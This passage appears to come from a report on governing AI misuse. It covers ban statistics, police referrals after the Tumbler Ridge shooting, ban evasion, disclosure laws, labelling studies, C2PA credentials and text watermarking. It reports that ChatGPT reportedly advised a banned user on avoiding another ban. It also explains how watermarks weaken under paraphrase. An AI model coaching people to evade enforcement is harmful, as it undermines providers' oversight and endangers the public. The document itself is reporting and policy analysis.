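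Dividing the reversals by all bans gives 0.12%, which would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned person appealed and reviewers judged every appeal correctly. If 2% of the 1.45 million bans were wrong, 29,000 people would have been wrongly banned. If one in ten of them appealed and reviewers upheld 59% of the appeals, Anthropic would have reversed about 1,700 bans. It would have reversed the same number if only 0.2% of bans were wrong, all 2,900 people affected appealed, and reviewers upheld the same share. Both cases fit the published figures, although the error rate in one is ten times the rate in the other.

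The periods don't match exactly either, because someone banned in December may appeal in January. These figures also exclude the violators Anthropic missed.

An independent audit of randomly chosen bans would be much more informative. If auditors examined 1,000 bans and found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. The auditors would need to read private conversations, but far fewer than the company's own staff already review.

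Reversals are more common on social media and other online platforms. Since the Digital Services Act began to apply, platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. Anthropic's lower rate does not prove that its decisions are more accurate, because its figures concern whole accounts, while many of the platforms' decisions concerned a single post. A company can also keep its reversal rate low by rejecting valid appeals.

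### What other companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide count of bans or appeals, but it does count government requests for users' data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for account content, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months, it received 75, 224 and 10 respectively, and it disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests.

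The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to break down their moderation actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction, and to report on users' complaints. Users can also take some disputes to an outside body, which matters because a company that hears its own appeals may be slow to admit mistakes.

But OpenAI and Anthropic apply the Act to their chatbots differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself, its search function, the video generator Sora and a few other services as covered. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers within the Act's scope, from May to December 2025. Google's report for early 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, which the Commission had designated as very large,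 but does not list the Gemini chatbot.

The categories also fit chatbots badly. OpenAI files warnings under "suspension", so its suspension count is higher than the number of people who lost access. OpenAI may also count several actions against one piece of content. Anthropic notes that the official templates are "not always suitable" for Claude. The European reports are therefore better for following one company over time than for comparing two, though a change of method could still look like a change in behaviour.

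Statistics can also fail to show whether a complaint system works for its users. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created a ChatGPT account in September 2025 for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers discussed self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with the chatbot, then submitted 20 reports of harmful replies through OpenAI's form for European users, the same form a real girl's parents would have used. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them. This was a small test from one account, and it concerned harmful answers, not wrongful bans.

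### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police referral is the most serious step a provider can take, and OpenAI changed its approach to it after a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. It considered telling the police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted them only after the attack.

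The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI later found a second account, and the chatbot had reportedly given the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes some of the advice: "Just be clever about it." Follman, an American journalist, obtained some of the conversations and was still waiting for answers from OpenAI in late September, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

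British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the conversations and failed to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after its chief executive apologised. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI systems do, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

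Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later. Police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or they might only have added it to their existing file.

### When to tell the police

After the shooting, OpenAI made its reporting criteria more flexible and told the Canadian government that it would now report an account like the one it had closed. It still looks for an "imminent and credible" risk but no longer expects a user to name the target, means and time of an attack. This change is sensible because someone planning a shooting has little reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen.

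OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. It had over 900 million weekly users at last count, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many referrals led police to someone dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which could answer that question.

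Suppose that 100,000 users write something alarming about violence in a year and ten of them later attack someone. A strict threshold might lead the company to report five of the attackers and 1% of the harmless users, about 1,000 people. A looser one might lead it to report eight attackers and 5% of the harmless users, about 5,000 people. Police would get three more chances to prevent an attack, but they would also hear about 4,000 more people who had no plan to hurt anyone. The looser threshold may be justified if officers respond with a phone call, but if they send an armed team to a frightened teenager's home, the referral could lead to harm that an appeal can't undo.

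A looser threshold could also make people less likely to seek help. Someone having violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because it seems private, and the chatbot can then suggest a doctor or a crisis line. If they expect a visit from the police, they may tell nobody.

American therapists have faced a similar dilemma since 1976, when California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that they must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. The economist Griffin Edwards later compared states with different laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so one estimate is weak evidence, and people may treat a chatbot differently from a therapist. Still, it suggests that the deterrent effect could lead to deaths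 as well as a loss of privacy.

The argument for a high threshold is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify doing nothing below it. OpenAI can alert parents with linked accounts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In October it said that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats, and would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The last rule will inconvenience some historians and journalists, but far less than a mistaken referral would.

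Referrals are simpler when the law specifies what companies must report. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, NCMEC, once they know about it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. An angry message about a classmate is harder to judge, because the user may be planning violence, writing fiction or venting.

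Telling the police about most legal but harmful outputs is of little use. They can do little about 500 lawful letters sent to a council, but the council can discount the letters if it is told about them. Anthropic says it shares what it learns about the operations it disrupts with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so Anthropic decides who is told.

### Coming back under another name

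A banned user can open another account. OpenAI tries to detect new accounts opened by banned users and may ban a user's other accounts, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter still managed to return. An influence operation, probably Russian, also returned after OpenAI banned it. When OpenAI caught it again in 2025, its operators were using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

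Bans work better when new accounts are expensive. If a spammer earns $5 from an account before losing it, and opening another costs $1, bans will only slow the spammer down. Requiring a phone number or an identity check might raise the cost to $10 and make the business unprofitable. But it would also exclude some honest people who lack suitable documents or need to remain anonymous, and it would hardly deter a government that can afford thousands of phone numbers.

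A banned user can also switch providers. Some of the operators OpenAI has caught already used several models, so losing one account may delay them by only an afternoon. Providers could refuse anyone a competitor had banned, but then one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major chatbot. Sharing evidence, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, is safer because each company still makes its own decision.

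Enforcement also costs providers money. In the first nine months of 2026, customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers when it is slow to enforce its rules. The estimate doesn't measure harmful use, since a customer can break commercial terms without harming anyone.

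Anthropic warned investors in documents for its planned stock market listing that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, and that some violators might get around its safeguards or return through replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

### Customers behind customers

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, so the developer may see thousands of users as one customer. An authorised reseller knows who they are, but the developer may not. If a user asks the model for fake letters, the developer can either ask the reseller to act or cut the reseller off, which also cuts off all its honest customers.

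Unauthorised resellers are even harder to control because they spread their traffic over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic described a proxy service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The service mixed requests from people copying Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the service could replace it.

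Companies can also use subsidiaries to get around restrictions. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies continued to access it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic then barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Checking ownership is practical for a large corporate customer, but much less so for a small firm that signs up with a credit card, or for whoever that firm lets use its account.

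### Licences without a switch

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for the developer to suspend. The developer can't see the prompts, so it has to hear about a licence violation from someone else. It then has to identify the user, sue, and persuade a court that the licence is binding.

Developers can draw some support from an open-source software case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which an American appeals court held that someone who ignores a licence's conditions may infringe copyright. The licence in that case required users to credit the authors and record their changes.

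Restrictions on how someone uses a model are harder to enforce through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, another appeals court ruled that breaking a licence's rules infringes copyright only if it also violates one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. Writing a deceptive letter with a lawfully downloaded model may not violate any of those rights. Copyright may also not protect a model's parameters at all, because American copyright requires a human author and an automated training process sets the parameters.

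The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. It would have to prove that the user had agreed to the licence and, to recover much money, that the violation had caused it a loss. The 500 letters waste the council's time, but the developer loses almost nothing.

No major developer is publicly known to have won a court judgment against someone for using an open-weight model for a forbidden purpose. In November 2024 Reuters reported one of the best-known apparent violations, in which Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the army, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company called the project unauthorised. But Meta had no account to close, and suing researchers at Chinese military institutions would have been difficult and probably futile.

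These licences do influence companies with assets and a reputation to protect. A large software firm building on Llama will have its lawyers read the restrictions and will probably follow them, because a lawsuit or public accusation would hurt it. But an anonymous person who wants 500 letters can ignore the licence at almost no risk.

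## Telling people that AI was involved

If someone writes 500 letters with a model on their own computer, no company can close their account, but a law could still require them to disclose that AI wrote the letters. The planning officer would then know that AI wrote each one, but couldn't tell from the disclosure which letters came from honest residents, since they use AI too.

Disclosure can apply to a conversation, a piece of content or a decision. A lonely user may want to know whether a sympathetic listener is human. A voter may want to know whether a candidate spoke the words in a video, and a rejected rental applicant may want to know whether software ranked the applications. Companies and legislators have written separate rules for each type of disclosure.

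### Company rules

A business that puts Claude in a public chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The notice doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. A permanent line above the text box would be enough, even if regular users stop noticing it.

OpenAI's usage policies don't include a general duty to tell people that AI was involved. OpenAI relies instead on its bans on deceit and impersonation, so a company's chatbot would break the rules by claiming to be human, but probably not by failing to say that it is AI. OpenAI's service terms are stricter about Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers who use it must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

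| What the person learns | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are talking to AI | Businesses must say so | No general rule, but bans deceit | No general rule, but bans deceptive impersonation |
| AI made the content | Users must disclose synthetic media that seems to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet | Customers must disclose Prompt-to-Voice speech | Users must not claim, in order to deceive, that a human alone made it |
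| AI shaped a decision about them | Users must say so in high-risk areas | Requires human review, not disclosure | Requires human supervision, not disclosure |

Google's rule on content is the broadest of the three, but it applies only to people who lie about where something came from. Someone who posts an AI-generated picture without saying so doesn't clearly break the rule.

In 2025, Anthropic required disclosure in high-risk areas only when the output went to consumers. It now requires disclosure to anyone who is the subject of a decision, so an employer that uses Claude internally to rank applicants has to tell them. But the policy sets no deadline for disclosure, and an applicant who learns about the AI after a rejection can do little except ask for the decision to be reviewed. Applicants also usually can't enforce a contract between the employer and an AI company, so they need a law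 that lets them enforce disclosure.

### Article 50 in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made several of these disclosures compulsory since 2 August 2026. The provider of a chatbot must design it to tell people, by their first interaction at the latest, that it is an AI system. Some police systems are exempt, as are cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A sentence buried in the terms of use doesn't count, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators will probably follow them.

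An AI agent that contacts people must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If an agent emailed wind farm objections to a council in Denmark, its provider would have to design it to name the person behind the campaign. But if a campaigner had a model write the same objections and then sent them personally, this rule wouldn't apply, because the council wouldn't be dealing directly with the AI system.

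For content, the Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, to synthetic text, images, audio and video, unless the system only helps with standard editing or barely changes the material. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no disclosure if a human has reviewed it, beyond a quick grammar check, and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written summary without a label once an editor has checked it.

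The rule is lighter for satire and fiction. The creator must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a comedy programme could state in its opening titles that its footage of the prime minister singing is a deepfake.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, and a platform that only hosts the clip has none under Article 50. The AI provider must still mark the file, but viewers won't learn anything from the mark unless software reads it.

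Disclosure of AI's role in decisions about people mostly comes under other provisions. Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when they are using AI to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. Article 26 requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to tell the people affected, but legislators have postponed that duty to December 2027. Until then, the EU's data protection law covers some of these cases by requiring organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. That duty might not apply to a letting agency whose staff make the final choice, though the EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

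Article 50 itself has had only a short delay. The EU published an amending regulation on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation gave providers of systems on the market before August until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay does not apply to the other disclosures. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

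A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the rules on marking and labelling content. Signatories can expect regulators to concentrate on whether they follow the code, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed at least part of the code by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI.

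### California, New York and China

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A later amendment moved its start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, offer a free tool that detects it, and give users the option of adding a visible label. A user who wants to deceive people will decline that option. The Act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't affect the wind farm letters. Each violation can cost a provider $5,000 a day. From 2027, large platforms must also show users any provenance data they find in a post.

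California has separate laws for conversations with bots. Since 2019, it has been illegal to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The companion chatbot law of 2026 requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the operator must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts customer service bots and some video game characters.

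New York requires companion apps to remind all users, including adults, that they are talking to an AI. The apps must do this at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing.

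China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on users and platforms as well as AI providers. Providers must add a visible or audible label to AI content that might confuse the public, such as cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic scenes. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms check the metadata and, depending on the evidence, label a post as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected AI-generated.

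A provider can supply content without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record for at least six months. Nobody may remove or forge a label. The rules set no fines of their own, and the authorities punish violations under existing laws. The rules also apply to private individuals, so someone who could post an unlabelled deepfake as a prank in France would break them by doing so in China.

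### What a label does to the reader

These laws assume that people will judge content better if they know where it came from. Altay and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, who rated true and false headlines, some written by people and some by AI. The label "AI-generated" made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that AI had written the headlines labelled "AI-generated" without human supervision.

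Telling readers that AI wrote an argument may not change how much it persuades them. In a 2025 study, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. Some participants were told that AI wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to the size of the shift. One plausible explanation is that an argument gives readers reasons to evaluate, so they rely less on its source than they would with a bare headline.

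*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the EU's approach a week before Article 50 took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. The last group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

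| Disclosure | Average change in opinion, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions gave people new information, and they argued back more, thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it.

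That last result gives campaigns a reason to avoid honest disclosure. They could also describe their instructions falsely, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want any such disclosure to be binding and open to audit. Participants in the experiment had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, but real voters could close the window as soon as they read the notice. People might also stop reading the notice after seeing it 50 times.

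Disclosing AI use can reduce trust outside politics too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure had this effect, even among people who already suspected AI use. But the penalty isn't universal. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story and varied the author line. The label had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable people found the story, but they estimated that a "human" story had taken about two and a half hours to write and an "AI" story far less. That difference may not matter much for fiction, but a planning officer may reasonably treat the effort behind a letter as evidence that its author cares.

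### The posts without a label

A label can also change how people see the content around it. If a platform marks some posts as false, readers may assume it has checked the rest. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in 2020. In their experiments with more than 6,800 people, warnings on some false headlines made unmarked headlines look more accurate. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect. Explaining the labelling policy doesn't remove it, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

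AI labels seem to cause a similar problem. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and to doubt true claims illustrated with labeled AI-generated images.

A small calculation shows why this extra trust in unlabelled videos is a mistake. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 political videos. AI made 200 of them, and 50 of those 200 are deceptive. Honest creators label 60 of the other 150, and the deceivers label none. The chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made falls from 20% to about 15%. But all 50 deceptive videos are among the 940 without a label, so the chance that an unlabelled video is deceptive rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%.

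A label about origin differs from a warning about deception. The label "AI made this" fits both a charity's illustration of a flood and a fabricated confession by a prime minister, but of the two, only the confession calls for the warning "This may mislead you." That warning would also suit a genuine photograph with a false caption. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but that a label about origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings did more to discourage sharing.

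Legislators still have a good reason to prefer labels about origin. Whether AI made a video is a fact that its maker knows, while deciding whether the video misleads requires judgement. A government that required platforms to make that judgement would revive the arguments that led Britain to drop its "legal but harmful" duties. Publishing a chatbot's instructions avoids part of this difficulty, because the instructions are also a matter of fact but reveal a good deal about the chatbot's purpose.

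Even a clear warning that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing viewers. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, cites several papers that question how well labels work. One is by Clark and Lewandowsky, who showed people deepfake videos of someone apparently confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who believed a warning that the video was fake were still influenced by it when judging the person.

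### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested disclosure rules on a large scale. By early September, sponsors had spent just under $80 million on at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found that Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups had sponsored 80% of these ads.

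The share of ads that disclosed AI fell as the list grew. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 AI ads, and 48% of them had a disclaimer, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By September, 31% of the ads on the longer list had one. If all the May ads were still on the list, about 27% of the newer ones disclosed AI.

The true share of AI ads without a disclaimer was probably higher. The project's staff found ads partly by searching for disclaimers, and also through news reports and by spotting AI content themselves, so they were most likely to miss ads with convincing AI content and no label. But a missing disclaimer doesn't prove deception, because the list includes ads that AI only enhanced, and many states required no label.

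No federal law required political ads to disclose the use of AI. By June 2026, more than 30 states had some rule on AI in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Most required a clear label on deepfakes, and a few, including Colorado and Washington, also required a disclosure in the file's metadata. Courts had already struck down broader laws in California and Hawaii. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had their own disclosure rules for political ads.

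Texas had one of the most prominent races and little regulation of this kind. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a disclosure bill passed the state's House but stalled in its Senate. In January, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-generated video of a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", without disclosing the use of AI. A YouTube parody that turned President Trump into a baby did carry the label "Altered or synthetic content", although very few viewers probably needed it to tell that the video was fake.

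Later fakes were more convincing. PolitiFact described ads in which a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, said that Jesus "was a radical feminist" at an event that never happened. The Express Tribune reported that the national Republican committee for Senate races put the words "AI-generated" on an ad with its own artificial Talarico. The label is better than nothing, but viewers can't tell from it which of the statements Talarico actually made.

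States with disclosure laws found them slow to enforce. Oregon opened an investigation into Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who posted many AI videos during a primary for Congress. OPB (2026) called it a test case for a two-year-old law, but Lockwood had already lost by then. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an ad by the Republican candidate for governor that allegedly lacked the required label, and the candidate called the ad satire, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Many states regulate satire more loosely, so a campaign can claim that its ad is satire and dispute the point until after the vote.

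Nobody has measured how many votes these ads changed, or whether more labels would have made a difference. The experiments suggest that a small "AI-generated" label would have helped viewers who mistook fake footage for real, but would have done much less to weaken an attack they already found persuasive.

### Harms that survive disclosure

Disclosure works best when the harm comes from people being wrong about who or what they are dealing with. A label could stop a voter from mistaking a cloned voice for the candidate's. Naming the owner of 70 fake local newspapers would remove most of their value to a propagandist. A rejected rental applicant can ask a person to check the result only if they know that software ranked the applications.

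Telling users that they are talking to an AI does little when they already know. Everyone in OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial knew they were using ChatGPT, and the heaviest users still ended up more dependent on it. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, and Sewell Setzer saw it during months of conversations. A reminder every three hours may interrupt a long session, but most users learn nothing new from it. Public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that such reminders could hurt isolated people by stressing that their one confidant isn't real. This is only a hypothesis, but legislators also had little evidence for the reminders when they adopted them.

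Labeling a fasting plan as AI-generated doesn't make it any less dangerous. Labels also don't shorten the time officials need to read a flood of letters, unless they skip every letter labeled as involving AI. They would then ignore a resident with dyslexia who disclosed using a chatbot, but read all 500 letters from a sender who left the label off.

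## Marking and tracing AI-generated content

Users can leave off an AI label, so AI companies also add marks that don't depend on the user's honesty. They attach a signed record to a file or hide a pattern in its words, pixels or sound. When content has neither, other companies sell software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it.

### Signed records

Companies call the signed records Content Credentials. The records follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that built on earlier projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and many image generators and editing programs now add them too.

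Suppose a charity uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a flooded street, then crops it in Photoshop.

1. OpenAI's software writes a few statements about the picture, for instance that AI generated it and when. The standard calls these assertions.
2. The software calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the credential, so adding the credential doesn't change the result.
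3. The software lists the hashes of the picture and the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a secret key that only OpenAI has. A certificate links the matching public key to OpenAI. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.
4. When the charity crops the picture, the old hash no longer fits. Adobe's software writes a second manifest, which records the crop, lists the original picture as an "ingredient" and keeps the first manifest. It signs the new one with Adobe's key.
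5. A journalist who receives the picture opens it in a checking tool. The tool finds the latest manifest, checks the signature and its date, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificate. It then checks the assertions and the ingredient, and finally recalculates the picture's hash. If someone has since pasted a politician into the flood with a program that ignores the standard, the hashes won't match.

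According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, trust in the result depends on who the signer is. The journalist learns that OpenAI's and Adobe's software signed the picture, but still has to find out whether any street flooded. A camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake. The signature on a newspaper's photograph of a 2023 flood also stays valid when someone posts the photograph as yesterday's. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that credentials are evidence of how someone produced a file, while the event and the caption need separate confirmation.

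In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the C2PA standard. They found that its specifications don't achieve their stated security goals. They consider C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

C2PA could fix faults in its specifications, but it can't stop people losing or removing the credentials. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and most upload processes strip them out. Most genuine photographs never had credentials in the first place, so a missing credential proves very little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that checkers could deter removal only by treating a missing credential as suspicious, which would require genuine files to have credentials too. Genuine photographs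 from older phones that can't add credentials would then be treated as suspicious.

The standard has a partial remedy, a "soft binding", which uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance to find the lost manifest in a database. But credentials still work best for people who want to show that their pictures are real, such as newspapers, because a propagandist has good reason to remove the proof that a picture is fake.

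### Green words and red words

Text loses any metadata when someone pastes it into an email, so a lasting mark has to be in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to embed such a mark.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Before the draw, a method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The method adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

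After "The turbines are very", "loud" and "noisy" might be about equally likely. If only "noisy" is green, the model will usually pick it. After "Barack", the model will almost always write "Obama", even if "Obama" isn't green, because the bonus for green words is too small to change the choice. The lists change with the preceding token, so a reader sees no pattern.

Anyone who knows the rule for splitting the vocabulary can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test is

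*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is how many of them are green, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Someone who doesn't know the lists will use about *γT* green tokens by chance, so the top of the fraction is the surplus. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance.

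Suppose a letter has *T* = 200, *γ* = 0.25 and *g* = 90. An unmarked letter would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.12. This one has 40 more, so *z* = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of *z* = 4. If chance variation follows a bell curve, about 32 in a million unmarked texts will exceed it. An exact calculation for 200 tokens at this *γ* gives roughly 60 in a million. At either rate, a council that tested 20,000 letters written by people would wrongly flag about one.

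The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, which may not hold when a text repeats itself. If "noise" happens to be green after "turbine", a resident who writes "turbine noise" 20 times gets 20 green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

In one experiment with *γ* = 0.5, the test detected 98.4% of marked 200-token passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, such as text the model had memorised and was repeating almost word for word.

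Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If the letter had 40 tokens and the same proportion were green, it would have 18 green tokens, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Its *z* would be only 2.9, so the detector would classify it as unmarked. Paraphrase and translation also weaken the signal, because they replace the words that contain it.

OpenAI reports much weaker results for its own text watermark, textGrain. With the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text, it catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages, but 17% if someone changes a quarter of the words, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Of 500 marked letters of that length, the detector would find about 400, or 85 after that much editing. It would also wrongly flag about 200 of the 20,000 letters written by people. OpenAI tested a different method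 on different text, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but a council should expect results closer to OpenAI's.

### SynthID

A bonus for green words can make a model choose a slightly worse word. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid this. The method, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a small knockout tournament.

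The model draws several candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities, perhaps "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". A secret key and the few preceding words determine a series of random-looking scores for each candidate. A tournament then compares the candidates in pairs, the higher-scoring one in each pair advances, and the winner of the last round becomes the next word. Averaged over many keys, each word comes up as often as it would have without the tournament. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores for a finished text and check whether they are higher than chance would produce.

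The tournament changes nothing if all the candidates are the same word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, whose title can only continue with "Mathematica". Factual passages therefore contain a weaker signal than loose description, and the signal in code is usually weaker still.

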